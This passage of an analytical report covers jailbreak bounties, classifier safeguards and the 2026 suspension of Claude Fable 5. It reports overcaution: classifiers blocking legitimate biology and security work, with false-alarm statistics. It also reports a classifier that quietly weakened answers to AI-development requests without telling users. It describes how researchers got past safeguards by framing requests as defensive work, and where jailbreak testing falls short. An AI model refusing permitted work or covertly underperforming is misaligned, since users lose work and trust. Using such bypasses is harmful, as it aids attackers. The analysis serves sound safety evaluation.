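which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. After T hours without a success, the 95% upper limit on r is therefore about 3/T. For the 3,000 hours of the 2024 bounty, this gives one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours. With a higher rate than that, participants would have found at least one more than 95% of the time. The true rate could be anywhere from zero up to the limit.

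The same method works when there has been one success, except that the 3 becomes about 4.7.

| Test | Hours | Universal jailbreaks found | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2024 | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, final system | 1,736 | 0 | 1 per 580 hours |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | 1,000 | 0 | 1 per 330 hours |
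| Trajectory Labs on Fable 5.1, 2026 | 74 | 0 | 1 per 25 hours |

The public challenge gives a tighter limit than the bounty before Fable 5 because people tried for longer, even though someone succeeded in the challenge and nobody did in the bounty. Finding no universal jailbreak is weak evidence when the search was short, and a company could get a clean record by testing less.

The table also doesn't show that the 2024 prototype was stronger than the system in the public challenge. Even if participants found universal jailbreaks for both at the same rate, one per 3,700 hours, they would have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours.

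Even the best limit in the table, one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours, would allow many successes against a popular product. At that rate, a team of five working full time would have a 63% chance of finding one within five weeks. Participants in the public challenge spent more than 10,000 hours on it in a single week. If every hour had been that productive, they would have found about ten universal jailbreaks.

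The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the public challenge suggests that the rate rises as people learn. All four entrants who passed the eight questions did so in the last two of the seven days. If the rate were constant and effort were equal each day, the chance of this would be (2/7)⁴, or less than 1%. The prizes may explain part of the late timing, since Anthropic announced them on the third day. But even if the four did all their work in the last five days, the chance would be (2/5)⁴, or about 2.6%. If people get better with practice, a test that stops early will make the classifiers look stronger than they are.

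Adding up many people's hours can also overstate how hard a classifier was tested. The 183 participants in the 2024 bounty spent about 16 hours each on average, but the one attack that passed all eight questions against the exchange classifier took its finder 100 hours. If a jailbreak requires 100 hours of continuous work by one person, any number of people who each give up after 16 will fail to find it. Thirty people working 100 hours each would be a harder test than 183 people working the same 3,000 hours in total.

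Each limit also applies only to the system that people attacked. Changing the main model or retraining the classifier may remove old weaknesses and add new ones, so the hours spent attacking the earlier version are weaker evidence about the new one.

### How real attackers differ from testers

Most malicious users are probably worse at jailbreaking than the people in these tests. Only 2.4% of those who tried the public challenge got past even one of its eight questions, and about 1 in 3,500 got past all of them. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop an attack like its expert's. Few people are good at both jailbreaking and the chemistry needed to make a chemical weapon.

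The hours in these tests measure how long it takes to find a jailbreak, but only the first person has to find it. Others can buy it, or copy it if it becomes public, and may then need almost no effort to use it until the developer blocks the technique. Bounty participants report what they find, which usually helps the developer, whereas a criminal would keep a working jailbreak secret for as long as it was useful.

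Participants and real attackers also have different motives. At one success per 1,000 hours, a $15,000 prize pays an average of $15 an hour, which is not much for a skilled security researcher. Many participants may have stopped because the work was no longer worth their time. Criminals who make money from cyberattacks could earn far more from a jailbreak, and Anthropic expects them to be motivated to look for one. Salaried government hackers could spend months looking.

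Testers have some advantages over real attackers. Bounty participants can trigger the classifiers thousands of times, as Anthropic intends. A customer who did the same on a released product might lose the account, and Anthropic could study the attempts and update its classifiers. Real attackers also lack the public challenge's automated grader, so they would have to try out instructions for a chemical weapon to check them.

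Real attackers have more freedom in other respects. They don't have to answer eight set questions with one technique. They can ask only for the information they lack, combine several models as Trajectory Labs did, or wait for a new release with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic says that preventing every universal jailbreak of Fable 5 is probably impossible, and that it aims to make the remaining ones take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Judging whether it has succeeded requires knowing how long a jailbreak works before Anthropic notices it, which none of the bounties measured. Seven extra hours would hardly delay a weapons project that takes months, but they could matter a great deal if the failed attempts led an investigator to the account.

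### What counts as a universal jailbreak

Companies define a successful attack differently, and a small change in the definition can determine whether a classifier counts as broken. OpenAI's bounties require one prompt that works for every question, and for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 the prompt also had to avoid triggering moderation. Someone who got all the answers but triggered moderation would not have met that second condition. The condition is reasonable if OpenAI responds quickly, because the person might lose access before finishing a project, but less so if it responds slowly, because the person already has the answers.

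Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak also varies. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as one that consistently gets past the safeguards on a majority of the questions in a field. But when they report that nobody found one for their final system, they mean that no attack worked on all eight questions. The single high-risk vulnerability in that system worked on six or seven, so it would arguably count as universal under the broader definition.

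In the public challenge, four entrants got detailed answers to all eight questions, but Anthropic counted only one of their jailbreaks as clearly universal. The distinction matters to a developer because a universal jailbreak is easier to reuse on new questions, but it matters less to an attacker who already has the eight answers. Counting all four entrants raises the success rate from one per 3,700 hours to one per 925. But the borderline case was less serious than the count suggests, because a person who can supply part of an answer already knows some of it.

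An answer that passes may still be less useful than one from an unguarded model, because the threshold is only half the checklist score. Some jailbreaks also make the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with difficult multiple-choice science questions, its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. But AISI's universal jailbreaks reduced the models' accuracy only slightly, so defenders can't rely on this effect.

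Narrow jailbreaks are much more common than universal ones. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI, tests new models against techniques that have worked before. By the time Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026, 0DIN had 11 techniques that worked on it, while participants in Anthropic's own bounty had found no universal jailbreak. Both results can be correct, and a narrow jailbreak could be enough for an attacker who needs only one piece of working code.

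## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for all customers for 18 days. The government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model before, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS.

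No other bypass of a deployed classifier has such a full public record. Anthropic, government officials and an outside expert who read Amazon's report have given accounts of it, and they disagree about whether the classifiers failed.

### From launch to suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted organisations to help them defend against cyberattacks.

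Within two days, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's newsletter essay *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this as an alleged jailbreak. A jailbreaker may have got a forbidden answer once, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the answer was accurate, how often the technique works, or whether a weaker model would have answered without it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dismissed all the potential jailbreaks the company had heard about by 12 June as harmless answers or minor findings.

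Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing the new model that week. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's researchers found a bypass and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during an unrelated call. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including other companies' models, were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

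At 1 p.m. on Friday, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5:21 p.m., requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied even inside the United States, because US rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

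On 26 June, a letter from the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not address Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, therefore returned first, but only for organisations that the government had approved. The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

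### What Amazon's researchers found

Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, for her opinion of Amazon's report. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it.

By her account, the researchers tested the models on open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it found them when the researchers made requests that defenders ordinarily make. The researchers then turned the output into scripts for testing patches, which took several manual steps.

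Anthropic adds that Fable 5 in one case wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Amazon's concerns centred on such "proofs of concept", according to people familiar with them cited in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams often use proofs of concept to understand and fix a flaw, but an attacker can also develop one into a real attack. That may be why two readers of the report disagreed about whether it described test scripts or a weapon.

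The researchers used code whose flaws they already knew, which made the answers easy to check but limits what their report can show about danger. Attackers gain most from flaws that nobody else has found, and the researchers did not test whether their technique would make Fable 5 find one in real software.

Officials described a much larger failure. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that they believed Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Neither Moussouris' nor Anthropic's description of the Amazon report supports that. The other five companies may have had stronger evidence, but Anthropic believed on 12 June that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

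### The comparison with weaker models

After the suspension, Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. Many less capable models found the same flaws, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic lists for the one exploit demonstration could produce it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

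An attacker could have obtained these results with Kimi K2.7, which American export controls do not cover. Bypassing Fable 5's classifiers therefore gave an attacker practically no uplift on these tasks.

Anthropic had a stake in this result, although it says it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. It also doesn't report how many attempts each model needed or how much guidance each received. These details matter because a model that finds a flaw on the first try is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it on the fiftieth.

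Comparing models on tasks they can all solve also doesn't show which model is stronger, or what the same technique would do on harder tasks. A more informative test would apply Amazon's technique to flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this could mean either that Anthropic tried harder tasks and Fable 5's safeguards held, or only that the report contained no hard tasks.

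Finally, a model can offer little uplift over other tools and still be dangerous, if those tools are dangerous too. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration that week he had used a less powerful Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine". If weaker models can already do that, attackers would still have plenty of help with Fable 5 offline.

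### Why the government acted

An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they were below Mythos's level. This helps explain why Anthropic's argument about weaker models did not persuade the government. Anthropic was judging the bypass by the answers that got through, while officials were worried about the abilities the safeguards were supposed to hold back. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives a conditional version of the officials' argument: if people can easily jailbreak the safeguards, the national security risk could justify intervention.

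That is a serious argument, and a trivial sample of outputs does not refute it. The dispute is over whether Amazon's technique, or a slight variation on it, would also have unlocked the abilities that set Mythos apart. Anthropic says it would not have. If it would have, the government was right to worry even though the flaws in the report were minor.

The government's analysis is hard to check. Digital Today reports that the National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and that the administration judged the evidence sufficient, but the letter to Anthropic did not explain the concern. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI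 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's testing centre. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not have to (S&P Global (2026)).

The two sides also dispute how Anthropic responded. A senior White House official told Politico, as quoted by the privacy association IAPP, that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Trump adviser David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything and that the first call included no details. Another person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. A slow or dismissive reply from Anthropic would be a reason to distrust the company, but it would not show that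 its classifiers were weak.

Some of the government's reasons may have had little to do with the bypass. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a worry about China, which could also have tried to copy the model through distillation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had extended Mythos access to more organisations than the government had first approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The severity of the government's response is therefore a poor guide to how serious the jailbreak was.

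### Whether the classifiers failed

Moussouris told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report. In her view, the researchers asked for the kind of help defenders need every day with finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix, and did not bypass anything. She also argued that Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at defence, and that attackers would soon have foreign models just as good. Techzine reports that more than a hundred security experts asked the government to withdraw the controls. Moussouris notes, however, that her colleagues had not read the paper.

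Her opinion is worth taking seriously because she read the report and has long experience of both vulnerability disclosure and export rules. But she is only one expert, and Anthropic chose to show her the report. She and the government disagree less about the facts than it might seem. Fortune (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

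Whether the classifiers made an error depends on the standard. If the researchers' requests were harmless defensive work, as Moussouris says, letting them through was correct, and the mistake was Fable 5's refusal of the direct request. The case is more mixed under Anthropic's own rules, which treat finding flaws that other tools can already find as low-risk dual use, but writing an exploit as high-risk. Anthropic called the behaviour a "borderline case" and said it involved only routine defensive work.

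Anthropic's description of the bypass as narrow is also easier to defend than its claim that Fable 5's risks were comparable to those of existing models. CNAS points to a more worrying result from before the launch, when testers at the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days. They had not found a universal jailbreak, but a method that works throughout a long task could be more useful to an attacker than the one in Amazon's report.

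### The retrained classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may contain some information but not enough detail to help an attacker. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, so users who accept the fallback lose hardly any capability.

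The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. The 99% figure counts against her first prediction, but the extra false positives support her second. Anthropic did not publish how much false positives increased, so nobody outside the company can tell how many more harmless requests the classifier flags for each bypass it stops.

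Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the filter leaves the model's abilities intact and that tuning it to one known technique does nothing about unknown ones. The second point may be slightly too pessimistic, since a classifier sometimes learns to recognise requests that only resemble its training examples. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Suppose that 2% of harmful hacking requests used this technique and that all of them got through before the repair. Blocking 99% of them would raise the classifier's overall recall by just under two percentage points. If 40% used it, the gain would be almost 40 points. We can't say how much safer the repair made Fable 5 without knowing the real share.

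According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this account of CAISI's view to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber writes that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not include that claim.

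If CAISI did think the old safeguards were that strong, that seems to conflict with Kessler's testimony, where he pointed to CAISI when asked who had analysed the risk. The two are compatible if CAISI, or someone above it, thought the model was so capable that even very strong safeguards left too much risk. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not settle the matter when he withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a statement that refers to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models but does not explain how far the new classifier had reduced them.

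### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how bad the bypass was. During the suspension they began to discuss one, and in early July Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It grades a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
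| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or much faster work for experts |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Needs months of specialist work, or stays confidential | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

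The evaluator adds the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The evaluator may not lower the level but may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has produced a critical new flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to block it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's scored examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already explain gets CJS-0.

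Two of the axes concern different kinds of skill. Capability gain is about hacking skill, and measures whether the output would help an expert or only a beginner. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models. A jailbreak that only a skilled prompter can carry out may still produce something that even experts would struggle to write.

If a jailbreak scores zero on the first axis, capability gain, it gets CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known it is. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the jailbreak counts as serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, and gets CJS-0 today, although the model does the same thing in both cases. A severity score needs a date because a jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve, even if nobody fixes it.

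If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's bypass gave no capability gain and would also be rated CJS-0. It might have scored higher without the rule that zero gain means CJS-0, since Moussouris found the technique easy.

When several companies use the shifting baseline, each can report a low score even though attackers have gained a great deal from their models together. For example, if five models with equally weak safeguards can all help a beginner carry out the same damaging attack, a jailbreak of any one gives no capability gain, because the attacker could use the other four. The scale is useful for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, but adding up the scores would not measure the danger to the public.

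### Criticism and later proposals

Resilient Cyber compares the scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has given software flaws a score from 0 to 10 for almost two decades. CVSS gave companies and governments a common language, but many organisations used its scores to decide which flaws to fix first, even though the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. The US government has since replaced its CVSS-based repair deadlines with a method that takes exploitation into account. The jailbreak scale could be misused in the same way, because none of its four axes counts actual attacks.

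The essay also criticises the draft for ignoring context, because it scores the jailbreak technique and not the product it works on. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS had proposed a different set of axes a few days before Anthropic published its draft. One of them, "depth", would capture some of the missing context by recording whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended task that the model carries out by itself.

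Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, support the new scale but object to companies grading their own products. They argue that developers have an incentive to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. They propose an appeal to an independent expert and, later, an outside organisation that would receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company. They credit Anthropic for the reporting programme it opened after the suspension. Anyone can submit a hacking jailbreak for Fable 5 without a non-disclosure agreement, publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies. However, Anthropic does not pay for these reports, and its biological and chemical weapons bounty still requires secrecy.

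In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A shared standard would make it harder for each company to choose its own definition of "severe". It would not fully answer Barton-Cooper and Gleave, because the forum's members also make the models.

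### From one bypass to a measure of harm

Amazon's researchers showed that people could get Fable 5 to do at least one thing its classifiers usually blocked, but not how often the classifiers fail. A bounty organiser can count hours and attempts, whereas the public accounts of Amazon's test include neither, so the same result could come from a classifier that fails one time in ten or one time in a million.

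It is also unsurprising that someone succeeded within days. If 200 teams test a new model and each has a 1% chance of finding some narrow bypass, there is an 87% chance that at least one team will succeed. Officials would hear only from the teams that succeeded. A popular model will probably have a reported bypass soon after launch whether its classifiers are excellent or mediocre. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected some bypasses. A universal jailbreak found that quickly would have been much stronger evidence against the classifiers.

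None of the accounts describes anyone harmed by the bypass, and the only people known to have used Amazon's technique were researchers who reported it. Others may have found it too. Anthropic could have searched its 30 days of stored Fable 5 traffic for anyone else who used the technique between 9 and 12 June, but it does not report such a search in its posts about the suspension.

Reports like Amazon's also come mostly from people who mean no harm. Zhang and colleagues monitor real conversations, which can show both what other users tried to do with a model and what its classifiers let through.

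## False alarms and running costs in production

Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers, introduced in early 2025, raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. By the end of that year, a new version refused 0.05% of queries and added about 1% to computing. Both versions screened only for help with weapons. When Anthropic put much broader classifiers on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, false alarms became a common complaint, and biologists and security researchers often got their answers from a weaker model.

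These figures come from production traffic, the requests that real users send. Only production traffic shows how often people ask difficult questions, though a test set can show how a classifier treats them.

### What the classifiers cost to run

At 23.7%, a company that spends $100 million a year on running a model would spend another $23.7 million on guarding it. Cunningham and colleagues write that this cost and the extra refusals limited how practical the 2025 system was to deploy. They compared the 2025 design with three newer ones, and set its computing cost to 100:

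| System | Computing cost | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold saving, comes from comparing the cascade that uses a probe with the exchange classifier, the most expensive of the four. The saving over the 2025 design is about 29-fold, which is still enough to turn a major expense into a minor one.

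Anthropic calculated the figure of about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a large model. The percentage depends on what the guarded model costs, so even an efficient classifier can be relatively expensive when it guards a small, cheap model. For example, a check that costs a tenth of a cent adds 1% to the cost of a ten-cent answer but 10% to the cost of a one-cent answer.

The new design explains less of the fall in refusals than of the fall in cost. Anthropic describes the change in refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of production queries, so most of the drop must have come from something else, such as different thresholds, training data or traffic. The final system adds a probe to the cascade, which cut the computing cost to an eighth but added about 140 refusals per million queries.

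The table also shows that public data can predict a product's false alarms poorly. Cunningham and colleagues tuned both the 2025 design and the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But on Anthropic's traffic, the 2025 design refused nearly twice as many queries as the exchange classifier.

Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the final system in the background for a month, so no user saw its refusals. The rate could differ on a live product, where some people would rephrase a refused question and trigger the classifier again, while others would give up. Anthropic's post calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", although the figure counts all refusals, including those of harmful queries. The difference is probably small, since few users ask for help with weapons.

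### Requests, sessions and users

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. That looks up to 100 times worse than 0.05%, but one figure counts sessions and the other counts queries. If a classifier flags 0.05% of requests and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag in a session of 100 requests is

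1 − 0.9995^100 ≈ 4.9%

If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, and each error were independent, a session of 20 such requests would have a 1% chance of at least one false alarm. A session of 1,000, which an AI agent might produce during a long task, would have a 39% chance. Someone who asks a few questions may therefore hardly notice the classifier, while someone who runs an agent all day may find it unreliable.

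This comparison is only an illustration. The figure of 0.05% of requests comes from classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the figure of 5% of sessions comes from Fable 5's classifiers, which also covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and more. Anthropic did not publish the average number of requests in a Fable 5 session. If it was 10, the 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.5% of requests, ten times the rate for Sonnet 4.5. If it was 100, the two rates would be about the same.

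In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A conversation about viruses can trigger a biology classifier repeatedly, while one about tax returns may never trigger it. Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of requests in sessions of 100 requests, and every affected session contains ten flags. Only 0.5% of sessions would be affected, but the people in them would face far more flags than the average user.

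An average over sessions also doesn't show differences between professions. Suppose 3% of users work in security or biology and hit a fallback in every session, while everyone else hits one in 1% of sessions. If all users have the same number of sessions, the overall rate is about 4%. Anthropic could then truthfully report "less than 5%" even though 3% of users can't rely on the product for their work.

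The 5% includes sessions in which the classifiers correctly stopped an attacker, so it is not a false positive rate. Anthropic did not say what share of the flags were wrong.

### Fewer blocks, and what happened to recall

Anthropic reduced the number of blocks three times in the following five months. It announced the August change itself. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) relays the figures for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's launch page, and Pogorelec reports those for Fable 5.2.

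| Change | Reported reduction | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|---|
| New biology classifier for Fable 5, August 2026 | About 85% | Biology fallbacks, in Anthropic's tests across its products |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% | False positives on cybersecurity, and interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% | All blocks, in early testing on claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork |

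Fable 5.2's overall 55% reduction in blocks combines a 60% reduction in cybersecurity and a 40% reduction in biology. If all the blocks were in those two fields, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55. This is a rough estimate because the percentages are rounded, but it suggests that by autumn programmers and security staff were running into more blocks than biologists were.

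The reductions can't be multiplied. Two successive 60% cuts in cybersecurity blocks would leave 16% of the original number, but one figure covers only false positives and the other covers all blocks. The launch page for Fable 5.1 also gives an 85% reduction for biology. This is probably the August improvement again, because Anthropic says in the system card that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

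These figures also don't show what share of sessions is now affected. If a session that used to have ten fallbacks now has four, the number of blocks has fallen by 60%, but it still counts as one affected session.

A drop in blocked requests is an improvement only if the classifier still catches harmful ones. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. The developer could cut blocks by 55% by letting through 55 of the harmless requests, which would be a pure improvement. The developer could also report a 55% cut after letting through 50 harmless requests and 5 harmful ones, but the classifier would then catch only half as many harmful requests as before.

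For the August update, Anthropic says the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it gives no recall figure. For Fable 5.2, Pogorelec reports the company as saying that the safeguards are as robust as before. Robustness against jailbreaks is related to, but different from, recall on ordinary harmful requests.

The Fable 5.1 system card is more informative because it reports both recall and false alarms for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's classifiers scored 100% on recall and blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. To measure false alarms, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive.

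This is reasonable evidence that Anthropic reduced false positives without losing much recall, but the tests of recall and false positives both have weaknesses. A classifier that already has a perfect score on a fixed test could get worse at recognising unfamiliar requests without its score falling. The defensive sessions came from users of older models, and Fable 5.1's users may give it harder tasks that look more like attacks. Errors by the language model that labelled the sessions would also affect the result.

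Anthropic changed the rules at the same time. Fable 5.1 lets everyone search source code for vulnerabilities, although it still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have. Some requests that Fable 5 blocked on purpose are therefore now allowed, which reduces the number of blocks even if the classifier is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

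Even after these improvements, Fable 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, a less capable model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at hacking. If the company follows the same policy with future models, each increase in capability could bring back some of the false alarms that better classifiers had removed.

### Lost performance and interrupted tasks

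Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough idea of how much work false alarms keep a model from finishing. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computer-aided design, formal proofs and speeding up programs on graphics processors. According to paddo, none of them involves cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. In a footnote, Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which its cybersecurity safeguards intervened.

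Fable 5.1 lost about 8% of its score on work the safeguards were not meant to stop. The size of the loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Anthropic says the safeguards in this test were an earlier, less precise version, so the released model may lose less. But people choose Fable for this kind of difficult technical work, where the loss is larger than an average over all sessions would suggest.

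A false alarm does more damage in a long task than in a short chat. Someone who asks one question can rephrase it or accept an answer from an older model. An agent may already have spent an hour changing files when the classifier fires, and whether it can continue depends on how the customer reached the model. The revised system card for Fable 5 describes the options:

- In Anthropic's own apps, the request goes automatically to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered.
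- In the Messages API, which developers use to build their own products, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason. The developer has to write code for retrying it or turn on automatic fallback.
- In some other Claude interfaces, fallback is automatic and the customer can't change it.

If a developer builds an agent on the API without planning for blocks, a block may stop the whole task. In two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench, Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a zero for every task on which the safeguards intervened. This scoring reasonably approximates the performance of an agent that stops when blocked, but understates the performance of one that falls back to Opus and finishes the task.

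### Biologists and security researchers

*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the safeguards blocked harmless requests from various users before the August update, and that some sessions stopped mid-task. The blocking became a running joke, and one person complained that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

The update helped patients, students and clinicians more than it helped research biologists. Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because dual-use questions still go to Opus 5. False-positive figures exclude this rerouting because it follows Anthropic's policy, even when it hinders a chemist working on a new medicine by giving them the weaker model.

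Anthropic accepts these false alarms because it believes Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. If that assessment is right, even a very small chance of preventing an attack could justify a lot of inconvenience. But the biologists whose requests are blocked are also the people best placed to use the model for treatments and vaccines. Delaying their work harms patients, and counts of blocked requests don't measure that harm.

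Security researchers have a similar problem. After Fable 5 returned in July with a retrained classifier that raised more false alarms, users complained that the model had become less capable. Paddo reports that BridgeBench, an outside benchmarking group, reran its tests and found that the model was the same but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Paddo also cites the incident responders at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, who found in July that guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker.

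After the improvements in Fable 5.1, a commenter on Hacker News who claimed to be in Anthropic's programme for vetted security users said that Fable was still unusable for detection engineering, which means writing the rules that security software uses to spot attacks. This is defensive work by almost any definition. One comment can't show how common the problem is, and people who aren't blocked have little reason to post.

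### The hidden safeguard on AI development

Fable 5 launched with another classifier that Anthropic barely publicised. It screened for requests to help develop frontier language models, such as building the software that trains them or designing specialised chips. Anthropic said in the system card that it was concerned about helping other developers build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, and that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models.

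When a request triggered this classifier, Fable 5 still answered it, with no switch to another model, but Anthropic made Fable 5 less effective and did not notify the user. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, pointed out the passage describing this in the 319-page system card. *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, a wiki article that summarises the card, lists three methods: modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity and making small adjustments to its weights.

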